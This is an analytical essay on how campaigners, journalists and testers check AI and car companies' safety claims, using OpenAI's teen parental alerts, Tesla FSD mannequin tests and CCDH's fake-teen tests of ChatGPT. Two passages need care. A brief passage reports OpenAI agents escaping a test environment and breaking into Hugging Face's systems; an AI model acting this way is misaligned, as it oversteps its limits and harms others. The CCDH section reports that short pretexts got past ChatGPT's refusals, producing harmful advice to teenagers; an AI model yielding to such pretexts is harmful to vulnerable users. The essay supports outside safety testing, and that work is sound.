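# Outside Critics and the Safety Claims of AI Companies

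## Safety claims and the outsiders who test them

AI companies publish statements about how safe their products are, including what a chatbot refuses to discuss, what it keeps away from children and whom it warns in an emergency. Few people outside the companies check these statements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. Campaigners, journalists and independent testers do some of this checking without being invited. They use a product much as a customer would and publish the failures they find, often demanding that the company fix or withdraw the product. Finding a failure is much easier than telling whether the company then changed anything, and why.

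### One claim and its wording

In September 2025, for example, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, which let a parent link an account to a teenager's. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it flags. If the team finds signs of acute distress, OpenAI says, "we will contact parents by email, text message and push alert", unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI added that no system is perfect, but the only kind of error it then mentioned was a false alarm.

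That promise is a safety claim: a company's public statement, specific enough to test, that a product has a protection or avoids a harm. OpenAI's commitment to "put teen safety first" in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) is not one, because no observation would count against it. The alert is a safeguard, which is a feature meant to prevent harm, like a refusal, a filter or an age check. Launching it was a deployment decision, meaning a company's choice to release, change, restrict, delay or withdraw a product.

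To disprove OpenAI's claim, a critic needs a teenager's account with a working link to a parent's, notifications switched on, and a conversation that a competent reviewer would read as acute distress. If the parent then receives no email, text or push alert, OpenAI has not done what it said it would do. But the company could reply that the link was faulty, the words were not serious enough, or the alert needed more time.

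OpenAI has since hedged the claim. Its help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, from about the start of August 2026, says ChatGPT "may send a safety notification" in "limited situations". By late October, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* warned that notifications "may not identify every concern" and that a few hours may pass after a family links its accounts before any can go out. A single missed alert is enough to contradict the earlier wording, "will contact". To challenge the newer wording, a critic has to show that alerts fail so often, or in such grave cases, that the statement misleads a parent who relies on it.

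A critic who wants credit for making a product safer needs to show that the failure was real and not produced by the test, that it refutes the claim the company made and not a stronger one that the critic or the reader had in mind, and that the company changed the product because of it. The second point is hard to settle when the company's claim is vague, and Brundage and colleagues find that what AI companies publish about how well their protections work is often vague.

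### Critics and invited auditors

An outside critic is a person or group that publicly challenges a company's safety claim without being hired or invited by the company. Campaigners start with a result they want, such as getting a product off the market, and look for evidence that will persuade people to support it. Journalists need stories that withstand scrutiny and interest readers, so they tend to favor single, striking cases. Independent testers choose their trials beforehand and, at their best, publish the passes as well as the failures.

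One organization can be an adviser, a tester and a campaigner. In 2025 OpenAI named Common Sense Media, an advocacy group concerned with children and media, among those that had helped inform its parental controls, and quoted one of the group's directors calling them "a good starting point". A year later the group's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which reported, among other failures, that more than a dozen newly linked accounts had produced no alerts. It also called on OpenAI to stop marketing the product for now. The institute discloses that it takes money from industry, including the makers of some of the products it rates.

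Companies give some outsiders access. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for a demanding form of this, in which outside experts with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring what a system or company is like.

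They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors typically have a few weeks to examine several versions of a system through its API (the interface developers use to send requests to a model). These auditors can switch safety filters on and off and see a limited amount of internal material. The next level takes months and adds staff interviews and a partial view of the system's inner workings. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, auditors would monitor a company continuously and could rule out deliberate deception. Outside critics have less access than auditors at even the lowest level, because they have little beyond the public product to work with.

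Auditors depend on developers for this access. Developers take part voluntarily, negotiate the terms, and decide who gets access next time, so assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that would end the relationship. Funding can create similar pressure. Philanthropy and company payments currently fund assessors, and Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of rubber-stamping where auditors compete for contracts from the firms they examine.

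The terms of an outside investigation can be tight. In a 2026 case, autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, by the nonprofit evaluator METR. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions that the two sides had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model behind the breach, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

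A critic needs no such agreement, and being an outsider is a technical advantage when testing some safeguards. Brundage and colleagues observe that a test of account-level protections loses its value if the company gives the tester special treatment. To test whether parents get alerts, a critic has to look like an ordinary family to OpenAI's systems. Such research can break a product's terms of use, which exposes the critic to legal risk.

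### What a test from outside can establish

Critics mostly run black-box tests, which show only what goes into a system and what comes out. They may simulate a user, have an adult pose as a 13-year-old, or run a script that sends thousands of prompts and stores the answers.

Scripts usually go through the API because those tests are cheap and easy to repeat. But the API and the consumer product can behave differently even when they use the same model. According to Brundage and colleagues, a company can change hidden instructions, input and output filters, memory, monitoring thresholds, and the rules that route requests to different models, all without changing the model itself. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as a set of such settings and features rather than a separate model. An API test would miss nearly all of these, and it could not check parental alerts at all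 because they exist only on linked accounts. A company can therefore respond to an API test, sometimes fairly, by pointing out that no customer uses the product that way.

Testing the consumer product rules out that reply, but outsiders still cannot see why a safeguard failed. When no alert arrives, the software may have missed the warning signs, the reviewers may have judged them minor, or the message may not have been delivered. The institute inferred from its pattern of results that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). It disclosed the activation delay on new links only after the tests, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), which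 gives the testers' side. The August help page had not mentioned a delay. Fowler answers that alerts also failed well after the delay would have ended. That is the right kind of answer, but the cause of the failures cannot be established without the company's logs.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much a lack of inside access weakens outside tests. In one experiment they trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes, and used a second program to estimate how differently each classifier treated two groups of people. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the estimating program was reasonably large. Giving it access to the classifier's internal workings reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. In another experiment a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input, which the researchers had picked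 to look plausible. A program given only the final answers detected the swap no better than chance, however many queries it made.

These were toy models, but the same reasoning applies to real systems. An outsider who runs enough trials can estimate from a system's answers how often it gives bad ones, but more prompts will not reveal whether the company is showing the tester the same system that everyone else gets.

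The number of trials matters because critics publish two kinds of result that readers easily confuse. An existence proof shows that a failure can happen. One conversation is enough for that, and enough to refute a claim that "the product never does this". A failure rate is the share of a defined set of trials in which the safeguard failed, and estimating it takes many more trials. If a safeguard fails in five of ten independent trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19 to 81 percent. With fifty failures in a hundred, it narrows to roughly 40 to 60 percent. Forty messages from a single account do not count as forty independent trials if the safeguard judges the account as a whole.

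The failure rate also describes the set of trials, not public use. Testers who write unusually grave or devious prompts will find more failures than ordinary use produces, so a 30 percent failure rate in a test does not mean that the product fails 30 percent of its users. Tests can also miss rare failures. A safeguard that fails in one crisis conversation out of ten thousand would most likely pass a test of a thousand, and ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users by OpenAI's count. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that the worst behavior an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do.

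### How publicity might change a product

Even if the failure is real and refutes the claim, a company can ignore it unless someone with leverage over the company pursues it. Customers, rivals, regulators, courts, staff and investors all have such leverage, and each would leave different evidence of using it.

If customers drive the company to change, cancellations or lost contracts should come before the change, and the company should fix faults that buyers can see or read about. Parental alerts are a hard case, because parents seldom learn that an alert failed to arrive. Brundage and colleagues expect businesses and governments to prefer suppliers that pass rigorous audits, and they warn that without credible checks a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost. A critic's published test might also help buyers tell the two apart, though less reliably than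 an audit.

If pressure from rivals were at work, one company would fix a fault and advertise the fix, and the others would copy it. The dates of parental controls fit this pattern. Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, introduced similar controls in March 2025, half a year before OpenAI, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) noted. But both companies had been blamed for teenagers' suicides, so they may have been reacting to that rather than to each other.

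If regulators cause a change, several companies should make it at about the same time, shortly before a rule takes effect, and perhaps only where the rule applies. OpenAI wrote that it had consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware on its parental controls. Goyal and colleagues record that California's governor approved a law on children's safety and companion chatbots in September 2026. Any later change to ChatGPT's teen features therefore has at least one plausible cause besides the tests that critics published that October.

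A lawsuit should produce changes that match what the plaintiffs allege. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) presented the controls as a response to pressure from families. Litigation also gives a company a reason to soften its safety claims. Changing "will" to "may" protects it against the next complaint but does not prevent missed alerts, so a change in the claim is not evidence that the product has changed.

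The influence of staff and investors is harder to observe. Employees who take a critic's side can win a change before the criticism costs the company any money, and outsiders would learn of it mainly through resignations, leaks or court records. Investors care about faults that threaten the value of the business, so their influence should show around funding rounds and share sales, and when a fault carries legal or financial risk. Brundage and colleagues report growing interest in AI risks among investors, and some insurers already exclude AI harms from their coverage.

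The company may also have been planning the change anyway. OpenAI announced its upcoming parental controls in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, and wrote there that it had begun work on family features "earlier this year". If so, the lawsuit may have sped up the launch without causing it. Timing alone can't show which explanation is right. Better evidence would be a fix that matches the published fault in some detail and appears at the company critics named but not at its competitors, or an internal document in which someone gives the criticism as the reason.

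## Staged demonstrations: the campaign against Tesla's Full Self-Driving

A critic of a physical product can stage a dangerous situation and film how the product responds. Dan O'Dowd, a software executive in Santa Barbara, California, has been doing this with Tesla's cars since 2022. He wants regulators to ban Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes the car while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The industry classifies FSD as a "Level 2" system, which means the driver remains responsible throughout.

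O'Dowd founded the Dawn Project in 2021 to campaign against unsafe software in critical systems, and he made FSD its first target. The group began by reviewing 21 YouTube videos by Tesla customers, over seven hours of driving in all, for its *Tesla Full Self-Driving Safety Analysis* (2022). Customers choose which drives to post, so the videos could show what kinds of error FSD made but not how often. That year O'Dowd also ran for the US Senate on the single issue of FSD and won about 1 percent of the primary vote. The campaign then began staging its own tests.

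### The track test

The first demonstration took place on June 21, 2022, on a closed track at Willow Springs International Raceway in California. According to *Industry experts cast doubt over controversial Tesla Full Self Driving failure tests* (Askew, 2022), the car was a 2019 Model 3 running FSD Beta 10.12.2, then the latest version. The testers marked out a 120-yard lane with cones and stood a child-sized mannequin in the middle of the lane at the far end. A professional driver, Art Haynie, was to bring the car to 40 mph, switch on FSD as it entered the lane, and then not touch the wheel or pedals. The Dawn Project reported that the car hit the mannequin in all three runs, at 24, 27 and 25 mph.

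It announced that FSD did not avoid the child "or even slow down". But by its own figures, the car entered at 40 mph and hit the dummy at about 25, so it had slowed considerably. WhichCar, an Australian motoring site, also saw the car decelerate in each run and apparently start to steer away in two of them.

A more damaging objection came a day after the video, when the electric-car news site Electrek argued in *Tesla self-driving smear campaign releases 'test'* that FSD had never been on. In the advertisement's footage, the driver presses the stalk that activates FSD, but the on-screen line that predicts the car's path stays grey and the steering-wheel icon does not appear. Electrek suggested that FSD would not start because it relies on map data, which a private track might lack. On that reading, the car was coasting, which would also explain the low impact speeds.

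The Dawn Project responded with a sworn statement from Haynie that he believed FSD was on. An attached exhibit did not prove that it was, because it showed a settings-menu warning that appears whether or not anyone then uses the feature. The group then released stronger evidence, longer footage from inside the cabin in which the display shows FSD running. Electrek accepted this in an update but pointed out a new mismatch. In the first run of the new footage, well before the impact, the car alerts the driver to take the wheel, and it hits the dummy at under 20 mph, slower than any speed the group had published.

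*Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin* (Stumpf, 2022) and The Washington Post's *Tesla demands removal of video of cars hitting child-size mannequins* both treated the cabin footage as undercutting Electrek's original claim. They were right, because the display in that footage is direct evidence, while the theory about maps was a guess. FSD was most likely on in at least some runs. But the clips in the advertisement do not match the published description of the test, so a viewer cannot tell which run produced which number. The advertisement also left out the alert. The alert may have been a response to the driver's hands being off the wheel, as the test required, rather than to the mannequin, but warning the driver is part of how a Level 2 system is meant to work.

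Tesla owners and fans then tried the test with their own dummies. Stumpf reports that some cars stopped and others drove into the dummy. These results confirm that the failure could happen and suggest that it depended heavily on the set-up.

Tesla's lawyers wrote to O'Dowd on August 11, the day after Electrek's article. Tesla's *Cease and Desist* (2022) demanded that he take down the track videos, publish a retraction within 24 hours, and disclose who had paid for the tests and whether any of Tesla's competitors had. It relied on Electrek but claimed only that FSD was "not engaged at times", whereas Electrek had written in its headline that FSD was never engaged. The letter included no data from the car. O'Dowd refused and pledged more money to the campaign.

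The letter also contains the safety claim that the mannequin demonstrations were meant to test. Tesla wrote that FSD recognizes pedestrians, including children, and that "when utilized properly, the system reacts to prevent or mitigate a collision". This claim is hard to refute because a car that brakes late has arguably mitigated the collision, and a driver who sits still while the car approaches a child is not using the system properly. Tesla added that two of its 2022 models had avoided child dummies in tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent American body. Those tests rated automatic emergency braking, a separate feature, so they show that the cars could detect and stop for a child-sized figure but not that they would do so with FSD driving.

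### Fifteen collisions in fifteen runs

The campaign's next major test addressed some of these complaints. The Dawn Project (2022) ran it that October on a public road in Goleta, California, which answered the argument about maps. The car used a newer version of FSD, 10.69.2.2, and on each run the driver showed the camera that it was on. Testers pulled a mannequin, either 29 inches or four feet tall, across the car's path as it drove at 15 to 55 mph. The car hit the mannequin in all fifteen runs.

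Suppose that in this set-up the car hits the dummy with probability *p*, and that the runs are independent. The chance of fifteen hits in fifteen runs is then *p* multiplied by itself fifteen times, or *p*¹⁵. If *p* is 0.82, that comes to about 5 percent, and for any smaller *p* it is less. So fifteen straight hits put the true rate above about 82 percent with 95 percent confidence. (This is a one-sided bound. A two-sided interval would start at about 78 percent.)

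The runs differed in speed and dummy size, so there may have been no single *p*. The 82 percent figure still holds for the average across the fifteen runs, because varied rates make an unbroken string of hits less likely than a uniform rate with the same average. It does not hold for any particular speed. If three of the runs were at 15 mph, for instance, three hits out of three would only put the rate at that speed above about 37 percent. The calculation also assumes that the group reported every run. *The Dawn Project's New Safety Tests Show Tesla's FSD Is Unfazed*, from autoevolution, describes another demonstration the group held that month in a Santa Barbara parking lot.

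Of the fifteen collisions, the strongest evidence comes from the low-speed runs, in which the car hit the smaller dummy at 15 mph and the larger one at 20 mph. If a dummy moves out late enough, no car or driver can avoid it, and the Dawn Project's announcement doesn't give the distance between the car and the dummy when the dummy began to move. That distance matters less at low speed because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 15 mph needs roughly one-thirteenth as much road to stop as one at 55 mph.

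The risk to children on real roads depends on how often a child steps out in front of a car running FSD, how often the driver fails to brake, and how often the software then fails as well. The Goleta runs estimate only the last of these, for one arrangement of road and dummy. They are strong evidence that this version of FSD could not be trusted to stop for a child by itself, which matters to anyone who takes the product's name literally. They can't show whether a supervised Tesla is more dangerous than an ordinary car.

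### What O'Dowd stands to gain

O'Dowd is the founder, owner and chief executive of Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems and development tools to carmakers, including for automated driving. Stumpf calls it a competitor of Tesla's in that field. Hetzner (2022) reports in *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video* that O'Dowd's first newspaper advertisement against FSD drew accusations that he was acting for rival carmakers. He could profit even without such an arrangement, because Green Hills would have more to sell if regulators demanded more rigorous software in cars, and Green Hills' customers might gain if Tesla lost ground.

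This conflict of interest explains the choice of target at least as well as concern for safety does. The Dawn Project did not run the Goleta test on any other company's car, so its results cannot show whether Tesla's software is worse than anyone else's. Green Hills's ownership does not affect whether a car stops, but a stake in the outcome can influence how the tester sets the speed, the size of the dummy and the moment it moves, as well as which footage the tester publishes and how they describe it.

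The evidence for the collisions is fairly good, since at least some owners with no tie to Green Hills reproduced them. The group's descriptions are less reliable. The phrase "or even slow down" was wrong, and O'Dowd was generalizing from three runs on a track when he posted that Teslas on FSD would "indiscriminately mow down children". A sincere campaigner might exaggerate in the same way, so the errors do not prove a commercial motive. It makes sense to trust the raw footage over the press release, and to give extra weight to repeats by people who wanted the car to pass. Many of the fans who tried to disprove the test owned Tesla shares, as Hetzner notes, so they too had a financial interest, but in the opposite result.

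### The 2023 recall

On February 15, 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering 362,758 cars, nearly every car in the US with FSD Beta. O'Dowd declared partial victory, saying he was "glad that Tesla has finally acknowledged that the flaws we found" were real (Hetzner, 2023, *The tech CEO behind the Super Bowl ad warning against self-driving tech*).

Tesla had acknowledged no such thing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, published the filing as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), but Tesla supplied the information in it. Tesla stated there that it did not concur with the agency's analysis and was recalling the cars "out of an abundance of caution". It listed four situations in which FSD might break traffic laws or customs:

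- driving through certain intersections on a yellow light that is about to change;
- how long the car stays stopped at certain stop signs, particularly when the intersection is clear;
- adjusting speed where the limit changes;
- going straight on from a lane marked for turning only.

The recall did not cover the detection of pedestrians, children or objects in the road. The campaign's mannequin tests had demonstrated a different fault from the ones it addressed. The 2022 review of customers' videos, which looked at general driving quality, was closer to the recall's subject, but O'Dowd credited the group's tests in his statement.

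The dates also weaken the case that O'Dowd influenced the recall. His $600,000 Super Bowl advertisement about FSD ran in some regional markets on February 12. Tesla had agreed to the recall on February 7, after NHTSA raised the four problems on January 25. The agency told reporters that the recall addressed some of the concerns in an investigation it had opened in August 2021, months before O'Dowd's first advertisement. NHTSA had also obtained a smaller recall in February 2022 over cars that rolled through stop signs, so it had raised the stop-sign problem before.

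The campaign may still have made it easier for NHTSA to act, or harder for Tesla to resist, but nothing in the recall report indicates this. O'Dowd was right on the broad point that FSD had defects serious enough for the regulator to want a recall. He had asked for FSD to be taken off the road, but Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air software update, which he called "woefully inadequate".

### A school bus and a painted wall

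In June 2025 the Dawn Project and the protest movement Tesla Takedown staged a new test in Austin, Texas, where Tesla has its headquarters. A Model Y running FSD 13.2.9 approached a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, and testers pulled a child-sized dummy across the car's path. In all eight runs, the car passed the bus and hit the dummy. The same calculation as before puts the failure rate for this set-up above about 69 percent.

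Accounts differ on whether the car braked. The Dawn Project (2026) told members of Congress that the software did not brake or alert the driver in any of the eight runs. Dnistran (2025), who watched the videos, wrote in *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* that the car, traveling at about 20 mph, braked to a full stop, but too late. Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test* reported that the system had detected the dummy and classified it as a pedestrian. If Dnistran is right, the Dawn Project's own footage contradicts what it told members of Congress about the braking.

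Commenters objected that no human could have stopped in time either. They may be right about a dummy that appears at the last moment, since a car at 20 mph covers about 29 feet a second. But a driver who obeyed the bus's stop sign would not have been moving past it when the dummy came out. Passing the bus was a failure regardless of when the dummy moved or whether the software could tell a dummy from a child. A Santa Barbara Independent reporter who rode with the group saw a Tesla drive around a staged bus in the same way. Carscoops raised the other standard objection, that Tesla sells the system for use by a "fully attentive driver".

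Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer with more than 65 million YouTube subscribers, had reached a far larger audience that March. His video compared his own Model Y, which relies on cameras, with a car that had lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Alleged Self-Driving Tech Defeated By YouTuber With Cartoon-Style Foam Wall* describes his six tests. The Tesla stopped from 40 mph for a standing child dummy, for one that ran out from behind a car, and for one behind dazzling lights. It drove through the dummy in fog and through a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. The video had over 20 million views within days, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*, mostly because of the wall.

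Viewers again alleged that the system was off. Hawkins recounts in *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird* that Rober released raw footage showing it was on until a split second before the impact. A last-moment shutdown does not clear Tesla, because NHTSA had found the same kind of shutdown in 16 real crashes, and Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on within the previous five seconds. The raw footage also showed a speed of 42 mph, while the published video showed 39, which suggests more than one take. The lidar car came from Luminar, which sells lidar and had staged its own similar contest against a Tesla. Rober stated that Luminar had not paid him.

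The most substantial objection was that Rober had used Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, in a video whose title refers to fooling a self-driving car. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, therefore repeated the wall test with FSD on. InsideEVs reports that a Model Y with the previous generation of Tesla's computer failed to detect the wall on every attempt, and Paul had to brake. A Cybertruck with the newer computer and newer software stopped. Because the vehicle, computer and software all differed, it is unclear which made the difference. A video of one Tesla may therefore be a poor guide for buyers to another Tesla, or to the same car after an update.

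Rober's fog test is more relevant to real driving than his painted-wall test, because fog is common and hardly any drivers will encounter a painted wall. The fog test also relates to a fault that NHTSA was already examining.

### Tesla and its regulators in late 2026

In October 2024, five months before Rober's video, NHTSA began investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility. It had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it closed the preliminary stage in March 2026. It then opened an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a possible recall, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The central issue, according to NHTSA (2026), is whether FSD detects when its view is impaired and warns the driver in time.

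A second investigation, described in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers 2.9 million vehicles and offenses such as running red lights. The agency based it on owners' complaints, crash reports that companies must file, and media reports. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) puts the number of reported violations at more than 50. Outside publicity is evidently one of several sources for such cases, and neither investigation is about whether the cars stop for a child.

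Tesla, which now sells the software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), bases its main safety claim on a comparison of its cars' collision rates with an estimated US average. It concludes that FSD improves safety, but concedes that differences in how crashes are reported could skew the average either way. A mannequin test cannot refute a claim about averages, but driving past a school bus would still be unacceptable even if the average were good. The Dawn Project responds with totals from federal data, 3,069 crashes and 59 deaths since 2021, but a rate cannot be calculated from these without the miles driven.

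Outsiders have trouble learning more because Tesla has much of the detail redacted. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and that the company blacked out the reasons in its federal filings. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, met the same problem in November. Tesla's defense also rests on drivers supervising the system, which they do less reliably than the product's name implies. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) documents that some owners post videos of themselves sleeping or playing games while FSD drives.

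On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its newest car, the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or supervising driver. If a Cybercab hits a mannequin, Tesla cannot reply that an attentive driver would have braked. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an inquiry, opened the day service began, into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards. By mid-November, Tesla was taking orders for the car from selected customers at $29,990, according to InsideEVs.

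Critics can also make NHTSA respond by petitioning it to investigate a defect. Anyone may file a petition, and the agency has 120 days to grant or deny it. In September 2026 it received one alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed through active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos from social media as evidence, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the deadline at about January 21, 2027. The Dawn Project had accused FSD of the same fault in April, but the agency's opening document does not name the petitioner.

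## Tests of ChatGPT with simulated teenagers

Critics can test how a chatbot treats teenagers by opening an account with a child's date of birth, posing as a teenager and recording the replies. This is much cheaper than driving a car at a mannequin, so testers can run enough trials to report a failure rate and repeat the tests later to see whether the product has changed. Two groups have repeatedly tested ChatGPT this way since August 2025, while OpenAI was adding new protections for teenagers.

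### Sixty prompts, twenty times each

The first large test was *Fake Friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies. Its researchers invented three 13-year-olds: a depressed girl with suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who hoped to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each and opened three free accounts, all registered to 13-year-olds in the United States. In conversations lasting up to two hours, the researchers worked through the prompts and followed some of ChatGPT's own suggestions. Two of the three accounts received a harmful answer within two minutes of registration. When ChatGPT refused a prompt, the researchers could get an answer by giving a short pretext.

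O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reviewed more than three hours of these conversations for the Associated Press article *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, so CCDH is not the only source for the failures. They also found that ChatGPT typically warned the user before helping, and often gave a crisis hotline.

To estimate how often the responses were harmful, CCDH sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times. Researchers read all 1,200 responses and counted a response as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behavior. By that standard, 638 responses, or 53 percent, were harmful.

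The 53 percent rate is based on 1,200 responses to 60 prompts, each asked 20 times. If the responses were independent, the standard error would be the square root of 0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 1,200, or about 1.4 percentage points, and the 95 percent margin would be 1.96 times that, a little under 3 points. But repeating one question reveals little about how ChatGPT would answer a different one. If only the 60 prompts count as independent, 60 replaces 1,200 in the formula and the margin grows to almost 13 points, so the rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 66 percent.

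The wider margin is much closer to the truth. According to the CCDH appendix, only 36 of the 60 prompts ever drew a harmful answer from the API. Those 36 prompts produced 720 replies, of which 638, or 89 percent, were harmful. The other 24 produced 480 replies, none of them harmful. Whether an answer was harmful depended almost entirely on the prompt, so repeating each prompt added little information. Given that split, the margin cannot be smaller than about 11 points.

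Even this margin is valid only if the 60 prompts are a random sample of what vulnerable teenagers ask, but the researchers wrote them, drawing on earlier studies and on forums about self-harm. Some are clearly dangerous requests, while others are questions that a health textbook might cover. CCDH's chief executive also misstated the result in the introduction, writing that 53 percent of harmful prompts led to dangerous output. In fact, 53 percent of responses were harmful, and 60 percent of prompts led to at least one harmful response.

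The 53 percent rate came from requests to the API, which carry no registered date of birth, so it doesn't measure how ChatGPT responds to a 13-year-old's account. CCDH chose the API model closest to the one in the app, GPT-4o, and acknowledged that the two might still behave differently. In the app, 45 of the 60 prompts drew a harmful answer, compared with 36 through the API, even though CCDH sent each prompt to the API 20 times. CCDH suspects that the app's hidden instructions made ChatGPT more compliant. But in the app, its researchers had also argued when ChatGPT refused and built up long conversations, and either could have produced the difference.

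The missing birth date probably mattered little in August 2025 because, as O'Brien and Ortutay reported, the app did not appear to use birth dates. It became a serious gap once OpenAI gave teenagers' accounts their own protections.

OpenAI's response to the Associated Press did not address the findings directly. The company said it was working on tools to "better detect signs of mental or emotional distress". It had few specific claims to defend. CCDH had compared ChatGPT's answers with OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company intends its models to behave, and with terms of use that require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. OpenAI could publish both without promising that its models always behaved as intended or that it checked whether users had permission. *Fake Friend* was good evidence that a child could get answers OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to give, but it refuted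 little that OpenAI had said about how well its safeguards worked.

CCDH soon tested a newer model, GPT-5. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that the group sent 120 prompts each to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. According to Kaun's (2026) slides for CCDH, 53 percent of GPT-5's responses were harmful, compared with 43 percent of GPT-4o's. With 120 prompts per model, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 points, so these figures are weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse. The models differed far more in how often they encouraged the user to continue, which GPT-5 did 99 percent of the time and GPT-4o did 9 percent of the time.

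The scores of the older model, GPT-4o, are a reason for caution about all of these numbers. In *Fake Friend*, it had given harmful answers 53 percent of the time, and 47 percent of those answers had included a suggested follow-up. Changing the prompts or the scoring can evidently affect the results as much as changing the model.

In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate also tested the web form through which European users can report harmful content. Its researchers used the account of an invented 13-year-old in Dublin to report 20 responses on one day. OpenAI sent one reply in two weeks, according to the center's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The reply did not identify which report it answered, so the company may have treated all 20 as a single complaint.

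### Why OpenAI added parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls less than two months after the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) complained in *Fake Friend* that ChatGPT had no effective ones. However, the controls only loosely matched CCDH's demands. In *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), CCDH called for meaningful age restrictions, safer design and enforcement of OpenAI's existing rules. CCDH did not ask for alerts to parents, which were the most distinctive part of what OpenAI launched.

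The lawsuit that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed about a month before the launch better explains the alerts. An alert is an obvious response to the suicide of a teenager who had been using a chatbot. BrightCanary, which sells a child-monitoring app, lists the suit in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* among the reasons ChatGPT needed the alerts. Unlike a campaigner's report, a lawsuit also exposes a company to damages and to demands for its internal documents.

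OpenAI's claim that it had already begun work on family features is plausible, though the company has an interest in making it. Linking accounts, building software to detect distress and training people to review what it flags would be a lot to finish in a month. OpenAI had also mentioned better detection of distress in its response to *Fake Friend*, before the Raine family sued.

The lawsuit therefore most likely sped up work already under way. *Fake Friend* may have added to the pressure, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from the lawsuit's.

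Outside groups tested the parental controls within weeks. In October 2025, Common Sense Media found that alerts often reached parents more than 24 hours late. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* used a simulated teenager's account and found that some safeguards worked but enforcement was delayed. In November, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that ChatGPT and three rival chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still often failed to recognize other mental-health conditions. These findings were public well before OpenAI launched a teenage version of ChatGPT.

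### Before and after ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought parents would take three promises from the launch: ChatGPT would tell them if their child was in trouble, would not act like the child's friend, and would help with learning instead of just doing the homework. The wording is Torney's, and the first promise is stronger than what OpenAI promised, which was notifications in "limited high-risk situations".

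Common Sense Media, which receives funding from OpenAI, had an unusual chance to test what changed because its testing arm had been running prompts on teenagers' accounts since July 13. It repeated the prompts from August 25 to September 28, after confirming that the accounts had the new mode. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the results for more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch.

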